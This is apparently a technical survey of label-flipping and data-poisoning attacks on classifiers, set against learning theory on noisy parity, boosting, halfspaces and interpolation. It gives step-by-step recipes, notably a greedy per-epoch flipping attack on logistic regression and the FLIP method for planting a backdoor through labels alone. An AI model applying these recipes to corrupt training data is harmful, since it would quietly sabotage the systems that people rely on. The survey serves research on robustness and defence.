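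In their artificial examples, which each had 20 of 200 labels flipped, the advantage of choosing the labels depended on the problem. When an RBF SVM had to learn a curved boundary, its error rose from 2.5% to 21.75% under the strongest attack and to 5.9% under random flipping. The farthest-first rule, which was very effective against linear SVMs, reached only 2.9%. When a linear SVM had to learn a straight boundary, the strongest attack reached 10% error and random flipping reached 5.5%, slightly more than ALFA's 4.9%. The random figures slightly overstate the damage an uninformed flipper would do, because they come from the most damaging of ten draws and a real flipper gets only one. All the optimised attacks assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the entire training set.

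### Attacking logistic regression while it trains

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let their attacker intervene during training. Logistic regression improves its weights in small steps, and every example contributes to each step. Changing an example's label from 0 to 1 pushes the weights in the direction of that example's features. In each epoch, or pass through the data, the attacker receives a random part of the training set and sees the current weights. He then proceeds as follows:

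1. He works out the direction in which the honest data would move the weights.
2. For each example he holds, he checks whether its features point along that direction or against it.
3. He assigns the label 1 to examples that point against it and 0 to those that point along it, so that each label pulls the model backwards.
4. If his budget doesn't cover every change, he starts with the labels that pull hardest.

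El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this greedy choice is the best for a single epoch, though not necessarily for the whole training run. In two-class tasks made from handwritten digits and small photographs, flipping 0.1% of the labels in each epoch lowered accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% reduced it to the level of random guessing. In the ten-class versions, a budget of 5% lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%.

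These budgets are much smaller than those of the SVM attacks, but they cover only one epoch, after which the attacker chooses again. Over the 200 epochs of training, a budget of 0.1% could affect up to 20% of the examples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report no comparison with random flips. Random flips redrawn in every epoch would largely cancel out, so the choice of labels probably explains most of the damage at the smallest budget.

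They also found that, for a fixed number of flips, an attacker does more harm when choosing from a larger pool. An attacker who holds 20% of the data and flips a quarter of it does more harm than one who holds 5% and flips all of it, although both change 5% of the labels.

### What a chosen target achieves without optimisation

All of these attacks aim to reduce overall accuracy. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail on one kind of input can often skip the optimisation, because he only has to choose which kind. In the spam filter, flipping any 101 of the sender's 200 labels is enough.

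Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested targeted label flipping on a neural network that recognises vehicles from roadside recordings. The data set has about 9,600 clips covering six types of vehicle; 84% of the clips are of cars and under 3% are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck clips as cars, which changed 0.5% of the labels. The trained network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

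The attacker must be able to recognise a truck and edit its label. If the same 48 flips had been spread over all the clips, they would have relabelled one or two trucks. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack because, as Dahme points out, getting every example of a class wrong can't lower it by more than that class's share of the data.

The 48 flips were a small share of the whole data set but about 26% of the trucks in the training set, so the result is less clean than the headline figure suggests. Three-quarters of the trucks still had the right label, and a majority vote among them would still have been correct. The network may have failed because cars outnumber trucks so heavily that any sound the two share already counts in favour of "car". Dahme also names the small number of trucks as a limitation.

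The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook about zero percent of trucks for cars. If that network had recognised nearly all trucks, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but overall accuracy didn't change. The clean network was probably already misclassifying many trucks as something other than cars, so the attack may have done less damage than the 95.7% figure suggests. Dahme tested only one small network and didn't compare the attack with flips spread over all classes.

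### A backdoor made from labels alone

A backdoor is harder to achieve. The attacker wants the classifier to work normally on ordinary inputs but give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Attackers usually add the patch to some training images and relabel them. Someone who controls only the labels can't do this, because no training image contains the patch.

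Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning Is All You Need*, showed that labels are enough. Their method, FLIP, has three stages:

1. The attacker builds an ordinary backdoored data set for his own use, with patches and false labels. He trains "expert" networks on it and records how their weights change during training.
2. He takes the clean images and treats their labels as adjustable numbers. He tunes these until a training step on the clean images moves a network's weights almost the same way as the expert's weights moved.
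3. He converts the tuned numbers back into ordinary labels, flipping the images for which they favour a wrong class most strongly, until he reaches his budget.

The victim trains on the clean images with these labels and ends up with a network similar to the expert, including its response to the patch. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, FLIP changed 2% of the labels, or 1,000 of 50,000. The network gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of the images with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

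Here the attack depends entirely on which labels the attacker chooses. Random flips carry no information about the patch, so they cannot link it to a particular class at any budget. The attacker also has to know far more than Dahme's did. He needs the training images, a reasonable stand-in for the victim's network and enough computing power to train his own network.

When a class is rare, label flipping alone can make a backdoor pointless. Dahme also tried adding a patch to the relabelled truck recordings, and the network misclassified 94.9% of test trucks whether or not they carried the patch.

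### When careful choice gains little

Some data sets resist even strong attacks. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested linear classifiers against the best known attacks on overall accuracy. The attackers could add examples equal to 3% of the clean data, choosing both inputs and labels. Against a linear SVM trained to tell handwritten sixes from nines, the most damaging attack raised the error from 0.3% to 3.0%. On Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email, it raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8%. The initial error was a poor guide to vulnerability. On Adult, a set of census records, the clean SVM already had an error of 21.5%, and the attacks added only 3.2 percentage points.

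To explain the difference, Suya and colleagues derived the exact optimal attack for a simple case where each class forms a bell curve on a line. The best attack places all the added examples at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. This is an extreme form of the farthest-first rule, and it helps explain why that rule did so well against linear SVMs. If the budget and the range are large enough, the classifier reverses direction. With the class centres four standard deviations apart, its error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise the boundary only shifts, and when the classes are far apart and tightly packed, it shifts through a region with few examples.

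They also proved a limit for linear classifiers on any distribution:

error after poisoning ≤ average clean loss + ε × largest possible loss on a poisoned example,

where ε is the number of added examples as a share of the clean data, and the losses are those of the classifier trained on clean data. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total loss. Keeping the clean classifier is always an option, so the total can't end up higher than the clean classifier's own. If the average clean loss is 0.02, the budget is 3% and no permitted example can cause a loss above 3, the error can't exceed 0.02 + 0.03 × 3 = 11%. If extreme inputs can cause a loss of 30, the limit rises to 92% and offers almost no protection.

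The same argument works for label flipping, except that the flipped examples themselves can add up to η of error. But someone who only flips labels can't add extreme inputs, so the Enron result probably overstates what label flipping alone could do to a spam filter. For Enron, the distance between the two classes was only 1% of the range open to the attacker, compared with 24% for the sixes and nines. Suya and colleagues present the link between this percentage and vulnerability as a correlation across benchmarks. They tested the strongest known attacks on real data, and an undiscovered one might do better.

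The overall accuracy of neural networks can also be hard to reduce. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) treated poisoning as the same two-level problem, a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Their attack optimises thousands of poisoned examples at once, but on MNIST, with a budget of 3%, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Simple label flipping had almost no effect, and some earlier optimised attacks did no better, so in absolute terms careful optimisation gained the attacker very little over noise.

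In 2023, the same researchers published *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their new attack was considerably stronger, so the earlier results partly reflected weak methods. But for training to settle on a particular set of bad weights the attacker has chosen, the pull of the poisoned examples has to cancel the pull of the clean ones, and a small number of examples can only pull so hard. Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for the share of poisoned data below which the attacker can't reach those weights, however well he designs his examples.

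This obstacle applies to attackers who want to make a network worse at everything. FLIP and the truck attack also targeted neural networks, with budgets of 2% and 0.5% respectively, but avoided the obstacle by leaving most of the network's answers unchanged.

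## Which learning problems does random noise already make infeasible?

Even when the true rule still has the fewest expected mistakes under uniform noise, the learner has to find it. Some problems can be solved in polynomial time with clean labels but have no known polynomial-time method once even a small share of the labels flip at random. Polynomial time means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the number of features, instead of multiplying with every few features added.

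### Parity

The standard example is parity. A parity rule looks at a secret subset of the input's bits and answers 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs have four bits, the secret subset is bits 1 and 3, and the learner receives these examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 |
| 0011 | 1 |
| 0001 | 0 |

The learner can add examples together bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Under a parity rule, the label of a sum is the sum of the labels. The last example has a one only in bit 4 and its label is 0, so bit 4 isn't in the subset. Adding the last two examples gives 0010 with label 1, so bit 3 is in the subset. Adding 0010 to the second example gives 0100 with label 0, so bit 2 isn't. Adding 0100 to the first example gives 1000 with label 1, so bit 1 is. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve simultaneous equations. For 1,000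 bits, it needs slightly more than 1,000 examples and about a billion elementary steps.

If we flip the label on 0001, the same steps lead to the subset of bits 2 and 4, which is wrong about every bit. The answer for bit 1 depends on all four labels, and a sum of labels is wrong whenever an odd number of them are wrong.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the exact rate at which these errors build up. If each label flips with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

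1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

At a flip rate of 10%, a sum of four labels is right 70% of the time and a sum of ten labels 55%. With 100 random examples on 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 labels to determine each bit, and that sum is right 50.0007% of the time.

The learner could instead solve one batch of examples after another until a batch has no wrong labels. It can check each answer on fresh examples, because the true parity agrees with about 90% of their labels and any other parity with about half. This takes about 38,000 batches for 100 bits, which is feasible, but about 6 × 10⁴⁵ for 1,000 bits.

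The data still determine the secret subset. If all inputs are equally likely, two different parities disagree on exactly half of them, so any parity with an error below one half must be the true one. With ε = 1/2, δ = 5%, 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules and a flip rate of 10%, the formula for ERM gives about 900 examples. The obstacle is searching through the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) candidates.

Blum and colleagues sped up the search by keeping the sums short. They divide the input into blocks of bits and group the examples that agree on the last block. Adding two examples from the same group turns that block into zeros. They then repeat this for the next block, and each round doubles the number of original labels in a sum. With 100 bits in five blocks of 20, four rounds clear every block but one, and each sum contains 16 labels instead of about 50. Such a sum is right 51.4% of the time, and the learner can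 amplify this small advantage over guessing by repeating the procedure on new data.

The method needs a very large number of examples. This illustration starts with about five million and has to be repeated many times. For n bits, both the running time and the number of examples are 2^O(n/log n), where O hides a constant factor. This is only slightly better than trying all 2^n candidates.

Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but Diochnos describes the problem as a central open one that researchers widely believe to be hard, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that belief. Statistical queries don't help, since they can't learn parity efficiently even from clean data. Even estimating roughly how many bits are in the secret subset looks difficult. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) shows that a fast way to do this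 would yield a fast way to learn some parities whose subsets grow with n.

For problems of this kind, an uninformed group with 20% of the data can therefore defeat every known fast learner by choosing its labels with coin tosses, without even knowing that the rule is a parity. A parity rule that leaves out a single bit does no better than guessing. Spam filtering and image recognition are different, because many useful rules for them are right on most inputs even when they use only some of the relevant features.

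### Adversarial flips on parity

Parity is not much harder to learn when an adversary chooses which labels to flip than when the flips are random. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) considered an adversary who may flip any share of the labels below one half. They proved that, when all inputs are equally likely, a learner can convert this problem into learning parity with random flips. The result also appears in the journal version, *On Agnostic Learning of Parities, Monomials, and Halfspaces* (2009).

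The conversion is easiest to follow in terms of a rule's lead, meaning the share of labels it agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. If the adversary flips 10% of the labels, the true parity has a lead of 0.8. The adversary may have arranged the flips so that other parities have leads too, and the learner has to break up that pattern without losing the true rule. It does so in four steps:

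1. It draws two examples and adds them, inputs and labels alike. This squares the lead of every parity. The true parity's lead falls to 0.64, while small leads nearly vanish.
2. Half of the time, it replaces the new example's label with the opposite of another random example's label. This removes any general tilt towards 0 or 1 and halves the other leads, so the true parity is left with 0.32.
3. It picks a few random strings of bits and adds a random combination of them to each input, leaving the label alone. Every parity that doesn't answer 0 on all the chosen strings loses its lead. The true parity usually loses its lead as well, but when it survives, its rivals have almost nothing left.
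4. It runs the method for random flips on the altered examples and checks the answer against the original data. If the answer fails, it goes back to step 3 with new strings.

When the true parity survives, the altered labels look as if each had flipped independently with probability (1 − 0.32)/2 = 34%. For a general budget η, these steps give a random flip rate of 1/2 − (1 − 2η)²/4. This is possible because each new label depends on points drawn at random from the whole input space, as *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) points out, so the adversary's careful placement of the flips is lost.

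An expert who flips 10% of the labels therefore makes the problem no harder than random flips at 34% would, apart from the overhead of the conversion. A coin-tossing group would have to supply 68% of the data to cause that much random noise, so the expert may still need to control far less of the data. But if a fast method existed for random flips at every rate below one half, the expert couldn't make the problem infeasible at any fixed rate below one half. Feldman and colleagues combined their conversion with the block method to obtain the first non-trivial algorithm for adversarial flips, which also runs in 2^O(n/log n) time.

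Some well-known learning problems with clean labels can be converted into learning parity with randomly flipped labels. One is learning a rule that depends on only k of the n features when the learner doesn't know which k. A fast method for noisy parity would speed up all of these, which is another reason to doubt that one is easy to find.

The equivalence between adversarial and random flips holds only when all inputs are equally likely, because the added examples must look like ordinary ones. For arbitrary inputs, the block method still handles random flips, but adversarial flips can be much worse. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) cites a proof that, under adversarial flips, a learner that must output a parity faces an NP-hard problem, even if it only has to beat guessing by a fixed margin. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for many problems that most computer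 scientists believe have none.) A learner that may output other kinds of rule does better. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) gives one that handles adversarial flips on arbitrary inputs in 2^O(n/log n) time.

The conversion also requires that adding two examples produce another valid example of the same parity. Most families of rules lack this property, so the result doesn't show that random flips are nearly as bad as chosen ones in general.

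### When the algorithm is at fault

Random noise can also defeat a popular algorithm on a problem that other algorithms solve easily, and boosting is the best-known case. Boosting builds a classifier from a weighted vote of simple rules. Many boosters choose the weights by minimising a total penalty, called a potential. The penalty on an example is large when the vote goes against its label and shrinks towards zero as the vote for the label grows. AdaBoost, the most famous booster, uses the penalty e^(−m), where m is the net vote for the label. This penalty is convex, so it grows at least in proportion to the size of a wrong vote.

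Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that any positive rate of uniform noise can reduce such boosters to chance. For every convex potential and every flip rate between zero and one half, they constructed a data set of only four examples. Here is a version that defeats AdaBoost at a flip rate of 10%. Each example consists of two numbers, and all four have the true label "positive":

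- one example at (1, 0), which Long and Servedio call the large-margin example;
- one at (0.05, 0.25), the "puller";
- two at (0.05, −0.05), the "penalizers".

The booster multiplies each example's two numbers by separate weights and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. Any positive weight on the first number, with zero weight on the second, classifies all four examples correctly. AdaBoost also learns to classify all four correctly when the labels are clean.

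With 10% of the labels wrong, one copy in ten of the large-margin example is labeled "negative", and the penalty on these copies rises exponentially with the weight on the first number. If this example were alone, the best weight would be about 1.1, which gives the other three examples a vote of only about 0.05 each. The booster can reduce their total penalty by also putting weight on the second number, since each unit adds 0.25 to the puller's vote and subtracts only 0.05 from each penalizer's.

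The total penalty is lowest at weights of about 1.27 and 2.01. At those weights the penalizers have a vote of −0.04, so the classifier gets two of the four examples wrong. More data wouldn't help, because these weights were already calculated with exactly 10% of each example's labels flipped.

The data set depends on the flip rate, so the theorem doesn't mean that a tiny amount of noise makes boosting fail on every problem. At lower rates, the three weaker examples may have to lie even closer to zero. Long and Servedio leave open whether boosters tolerate noise below a level set by how clearly the data separate. They show that two common precautions, stopping training early and capping the total weight in advance, don't prevent these boosters from failing in general.

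One experiment used 21 yes-or-no features, and the true label was their majority vote. At a flip rate of 10%, that vote would disagree with about 10% of the training labels. Over 100 data sets, AdaBoost's average training error was 33%. The average was 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, two variants with gentler penalties.

Long and Servedio point to other boosters that avoid the problem by building a branching program, which sends examples down different paths instead of taking one weighted vote. These boosters tolerate uniform noise at any rate below one half, and at rates below 25% they would classify all four examples correctly. Another solution is a non-convex penalty, which in effect ignores examples that seem impossible to fit. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) proposed a booster of this kind, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments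 in which an earlier non-convex method, BrownBoost, withstood random flips.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the single weighted vote causes the failure, not the convex penalty that researchers had blamed. They kept a convex penalty and the usual boosting procedure but replaced the vote with other models, such as decision trees. Their booster then learned the best rule on Long and Servedio's data at any flip rate below one half. A tree can make a separate prediction for each of the three locations, so it never has to misclassify the penalizers to fit the puller.

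Long and Servedio had already explained the failure in similar terms, as a forced choice between many errors with small penalties and a few with large ones. In both accounts, the failure comes from combining a convex penalty with a single weighted vote, and changing either one can remove it. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner has seen every possible input, so their analysis doesn't settle how well more flexible models would predict new inputs.

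### Halfspaces

A rule that compares a weighted total with a threshold is called a halfspace, because its flat boundary divides the space of inputs in two. Linear SVMs and logistic regression produce halfspaces. Long and Servedio's boosters do too, so the four-point data set is a halfspace problem.

Learners can solve such problems quickly with clean labels by using linear programming. In 1996 Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala showed that a variant of the perceptron algorithm also solves them quickly under uniform noise, for any input distribution and any fixed flip rate below one half. The boosters therefore fail on a problem that a different algorithm can solve.

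*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) recounts that the search for a fast algorithm that tolerates bounded noise took about three decades. For most of that time, nobody knew a fast method that guaranteed an error of even 49% when each label flipped with a probability of at most 1%. The search took this long even though the amount of data a learner needs is modest and well understood. Bounded noise with a limit of η also looks milder than uniform noise at η, because no example has a flip rate above η and many may have a lower one.

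In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues found a fast algorithm whose error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most η + ε, where ε can be made as small as desired. This is the best possible result under uniform noise, because even the true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, but under bounded noise the true rule may disagree with far fewer.

Suppose the flip rate is 30% on one message in 30 and zero on all the others. Then 1% of the labels are flipped on average, so the true rule disagrees with 1% of them. The fast algorithm guarantees only that its rule disagrees with at most slightly more than 30% of the labels. A rule that disagreed with 30% would be wrong about at least 29% of the messages.

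Diakonikolas and Kane proved that this gap extends beyond the 2019 algorithm. No fast statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even if the average flip rate is close to zero. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the lower bound to η, and their result holds even when an overwhelming majority of the examples have no noise.

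Fewer flips can therefore do more to make this problem infeasible if someone chooses where to put them. A fast algorithm can find the true halfspace under uniform noise at 30%, but removing most of those flips and leaving the rest in the right places can make this infeasible. Removing flips could only help ERM, which compares all the rules, but a fast algorithm relies on summary statistics instead. It can correct these for uniform noise, but uneven flips distort different statistics by different amounts. If the flip rate on each example were known, the learner could add random flips until the rate was η everywhere and then use the method for uniform noise.

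In their proof, Diakonikolas and Kane use uneven flips to hide the boundary. They choose the inputs and flip rates so that positively and negatively labelled examples have almost the same averages, spreads and other simple statistics. The two groups differ noticeably only along one secret direction in a high-dimensional space, and no statistical-query algorithm can find that direction quickly.

This is a worst-case construction, and it would be hard to use as an attack. The attacker would have to know the true rule, and the inputs need an unusual distribution that an attacker who only changes labels can't create. The result also covers only statistical-query algorithms. These include nearly all known methods for such problems, but not Gaussian elimination, which solves parity with clean labels.

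The problem becomes harder still when an adversary can choose which small share of the labels to flip. Feldman and colleagues proved that even if some halfspace fits nearly all the labels, finding one that fits noticeably more than half of them is computationally hard under standard assumptions. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) showed that this stays hard even if nearly all the labels fit a much simpler rule, which only checks that certain features are all present. Both results apply only to learners that must output a halfspace. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) removed that restriction, assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute.

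All of these negative results allow the inputs to have any distribution. The table compares them with what learners can do when the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction).

| Flips on a halfspace | Any inputs | Convenient inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform at rate η | Fast, down to the best possible error | Fast, down to the best possible error |
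| Bounded by η | Fast down to error η; no fast statistical-query method can guarantee less | Fast if the boundary passes through the centre of the data; otherwise somewhat slower than polynomial |
| Adversarial | No fast method can guarantee much better than a coin toss | Fast for any fixed accuracy, but the cost climbs steeply as the target gets stricter |

The entry for bounded noise on convenient inputs comes from *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), which summarises the results for Gaussian inputs. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the running time for d features is d^Θ(log(1/ε)), so the exponent grows as the target error approaches the best possible error.

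*Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2005) gave the first fast algorithm with a guarantee for learning halfspaces under adversarial flips, for uniformly distributed inputs and a fixed ε. *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) showed that if learning a parity over a small secret subset of features is hard under random flips, then the running time for Gaussian inputs must grow at least as n^Ω(log(1/ε)), where n is the number of features. Under that assumption, no algorithm can be polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The proof converts the parity problem with random flips into a halfspace problem with adversarial flips, so a fast algorithm for the second would also solve the first.

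## Can random noise make a model fragile while its accuracy stays high?

It can, if the model memorises the wrong labels. An attacker can then make it misclassify an input by nudging the input towards a mislabelled example. Ordinary test inputs may rarely fall close enough to one to lower accuracy. Wrong labels cause the most fragility when they're spread over the whole data set, and random flipping spreads them this way without any planning.

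### How a model can fit wrong labels and stay accurate

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten of 100 training examples have the wrong label. One rule that fits all 100 gives the correct label everywhere except at those ten points. A new input almost never equals one of them, so the test error is zero.

If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.01, each wrong point endangers the inputs within 0.01 on either side, which is 2% of the range. Ten wrong points at random positions endanger about 18%, since some of the stretches overlap. With 1,000 examples and the same flip rate, 100 wrong points endanger about 87%, while the test error is still zero.

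Real networks change their answers more gradually, so each flipped label they memorise causes errors in a small region around that example, and some ordinary test inputs fall inside it. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies interpolating learners by how much accuracy they lose when given unlimited data. Benign overfitting loses none, catastrophic overfitting leaves the learner no better than guessing, and tempered overfitting falls in between. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is tempered. With plenty of data and 10% of labels flipped, it gets about 10% of inputs wrong. The paper found that deep networks used in practice are tempered too.

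*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple type of network and data, that overfitting shifts from tempered to benign as the number of input dimensions grows. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a fixed dimension, the smoothest functions through noisy data keep a constant excess error however much data there is. This happens because a smooth function that passes through a wrong value can't return to the true one immediately.

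A model that memorises noisy labels can therefore still be highly accurate, but this isn't guaranteed. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained an image network on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong and added a penalty that discourages memorisation. The network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy rose.

### What happens in trained networks

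Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, built a task from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to these two, flipped a share of the labels, and trained a network until it fitted as many labels as it could. Then they attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to search for a small, damaging change to an image.

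With heavy pixel noise, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped. With light pixel noise, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. So wrong labels made the network fragile only when it memorised them. The altered images that fooled it clustered around mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. On the full MNIST data set, adversarial error again rose sharply with the flip rate, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

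Networks fit wrong labels late in training. In the two-image task, the network had learned the correctly labelled images by iteration 20, when few attacks succeeded, and had fitted the wrong labels by iteration 160. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured a similar delay. Its networks reached interpolation after a median of 18 passes through clean data but needed 113 to 122 passes with noisy labels. Stopping training early can therefore prevent some of the fragility.

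Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, also reduces memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. If they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 had wrong labels, and the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine in ten of those. Adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit rare but correctly labelled examples, and then misclassify similar test images.

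Networks trained on clean labels are also fragile, and Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make them robust. Flipping labels worsens this existing weakness. To exploit it, someone must later alter the inputs. Doing so with PGD requires access to the network, which the flippers may not have.

### A guarantee for any interpolating model

Paleka and Sanyal proved that enough random flips make every interpolating classifier fragile, whatever its design. Let ρ be the largest change that an attacker may make to an input, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all the data. For two classes, the argument runs as follows:

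1. Take the true class that makes up at least half of the data.
2. Drop every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so this loses at most half of the class. The remaining balls still cover at least a quarter of all the data.
3. Draw examples until each remaining ball contains one from that class with a flipped label.
4. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. The attacker can therefore move any input of that class in the ball to the mislabelled example, where the classifier is wrong.

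The third step succeeds, except with probability δ, if the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) × ln(2N/δ).

The adversarial risk is then at least one quarter. With 1,000 balls, a 10% flip rate and δ = 5%, this takes about 850,000 examples. At a 1% flip rate, it takes 8.5 million.

In both cases about 85,000 labels are wrong, and the guarantee depends on that number, not on the wrong labels' share of the data. With a majority-vote filter, honest users can outvote wrong labels by supplying more data. This doesn't work with a model that fits every label, because it still fits the wrong ones however many correct examples surround them.

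An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues required the data to fall into dense balls that each contain only one class. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that CIFAR-10 meets this condition, since images from different classes are often about as close together as images from the same class. Their own proof deals with one class at a time, so it allows balls that contain more than one class.

The guarantee can also apply to only the densest part of the data. Suppose a fifth of all mail is near-copies of one newsletter, close enough to fit in a single ball. At a flip rate of 10%, about 1,500 training examples are enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%.

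### Why choosing the examples adds little

Paleka and Sanyal compare a uniform flipper with a poisoner who can place mislabelled examples anywhere. The poisoner is stronger than the strategic flippers discussed earlier, who could only relabel existing examples. He spreads his examples so that as many inputs as possible lie within reach of one.

The uniform flipper can't choose the locations, but he reaches most of the same regions if there is enough data. This is an instance of the coupon-collector problem. If 100 regions are equally likely, random flips need about 519 wrong labels on average to reach them all, while a poisoner needs 100. For N equally likely regions, the ratio grows only like the logarithm of N. Random flips may rarely land in some regions, but the proof can ignore those because they contain few inputs.

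According to the theorem, the uniform flipper achieves at least half of the poisoner's adversarial risk if the radius of permitted changes to an input is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The radius has to double because a random wrong label that lands in the poisoner's ball may not be at its centre.

Suppose the poisoner's training set has 10,000 examples, and his 100 wrong labels endanger 80% of inputs. With δ = 5%, the theorem then guarantees that the uniform flipper endangers at least 40% of inputs if he has about 190,000 training examples and the same flip rate of 1%. This requires 19 times as many wrong labels, a large difference in practice even though the factor is only logarithmic. The uniform flipper also gets a considerable advantage from being allowed a larger radius. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ball by about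 1,000, and a poisoner given the same larger radius might also endanger more inputs.

The formal theorem also covers only inputs close to a mislabelled example, not those that are vulnerable because they lie near the true boundary between the classes. It still explains why an attacker's expertise matters less here than in attacks on overall accuracy, which require concentrated label flips.

### Where the guarantee runs out

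For images, N is extremely large. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering all possible images of that size would require at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples when each pixel may change by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real images fill only a small part of that space, but this doesn't seem to be enough for the theorem to explain experimental results. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, a network's adversarial error was 80% both at a flip rate of 70% with a permitted change of 0.001 and at a flip rate of 10% with a permitted change of 0.004. For the theorem to explain both results, the images would have to vary in fewer than two dimensions.

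Any better theorem would need further assumptions. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they lie so far apart that a classifier can fit every wrong label and remain robust. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for training sets of up to 1.01^d examples in d dimensions. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, that limit is about 19 trillion examples.

Like the rule on the line, the classifier in that proof is wrong only at isolated points, and networks don't learn such rules. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network's inductive bias, meaning its preference for some rules over others that fit equally well, makes the damage worse. Natural images lie near a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. Training data shape the network's answers along the sheet but have little effect on its answers just off it. A region where the network is wrong can then be shaped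 like a T, narrow where it meets the sheet and wide just above it. An attacker can reach the wide part by moving an input slightly off the sheet.

They found this pattern in a small network trained on 50 points with 10% of the labels flipped. Moving inputs by 0.04 in a direction in which the data hardly varied changed nearly all of the network's answers. They offer this as an illustration, not a full explanation. They also conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons.

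The theorem covers only models that interpolate, so it doesn't apply to the majority-vote filter or to a network whose training stops before it memorises the wrong labels.

### More data can make things worse

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies the same question for numerical labels with random errors. Without an attacker, the best interpolating methods learn as fast as the best methods overall. With an attacker, every interpolating method has extra error, because the attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest label error. More data puts more training points within reach, so the largest label error among them grows. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size".

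The simulation fitted curves to 80 noisy points between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error for one of the curves.

| Method | No attack | Inputs moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, but forced to within 0.3 of every training label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel, exact interpolation | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Neural network, exact interpolation | 0.823 | 2.639 |

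The singular kernel, a local average that gives overwhelming weight to the nearest points, performs almost as well as the first method until someone moves the inputs. The network's results varied widely between runs.

In this theory, more dimensions make a model less fragile because they put more distance between training points. Interpolation becomes seriously damaging once the permitted change to an input reaches about n^(−1/d), for n examples in d dimensions. With 50,000 examples and inputs between 0 and 1, this threshold is 0.00002 in one dimension but about 0.34 in ten, ignoring constants. Trained image networks have inputs with thousands of dimensions but are fragile to far smaller changes, which again suggests that their inductive bias is partly responsible.

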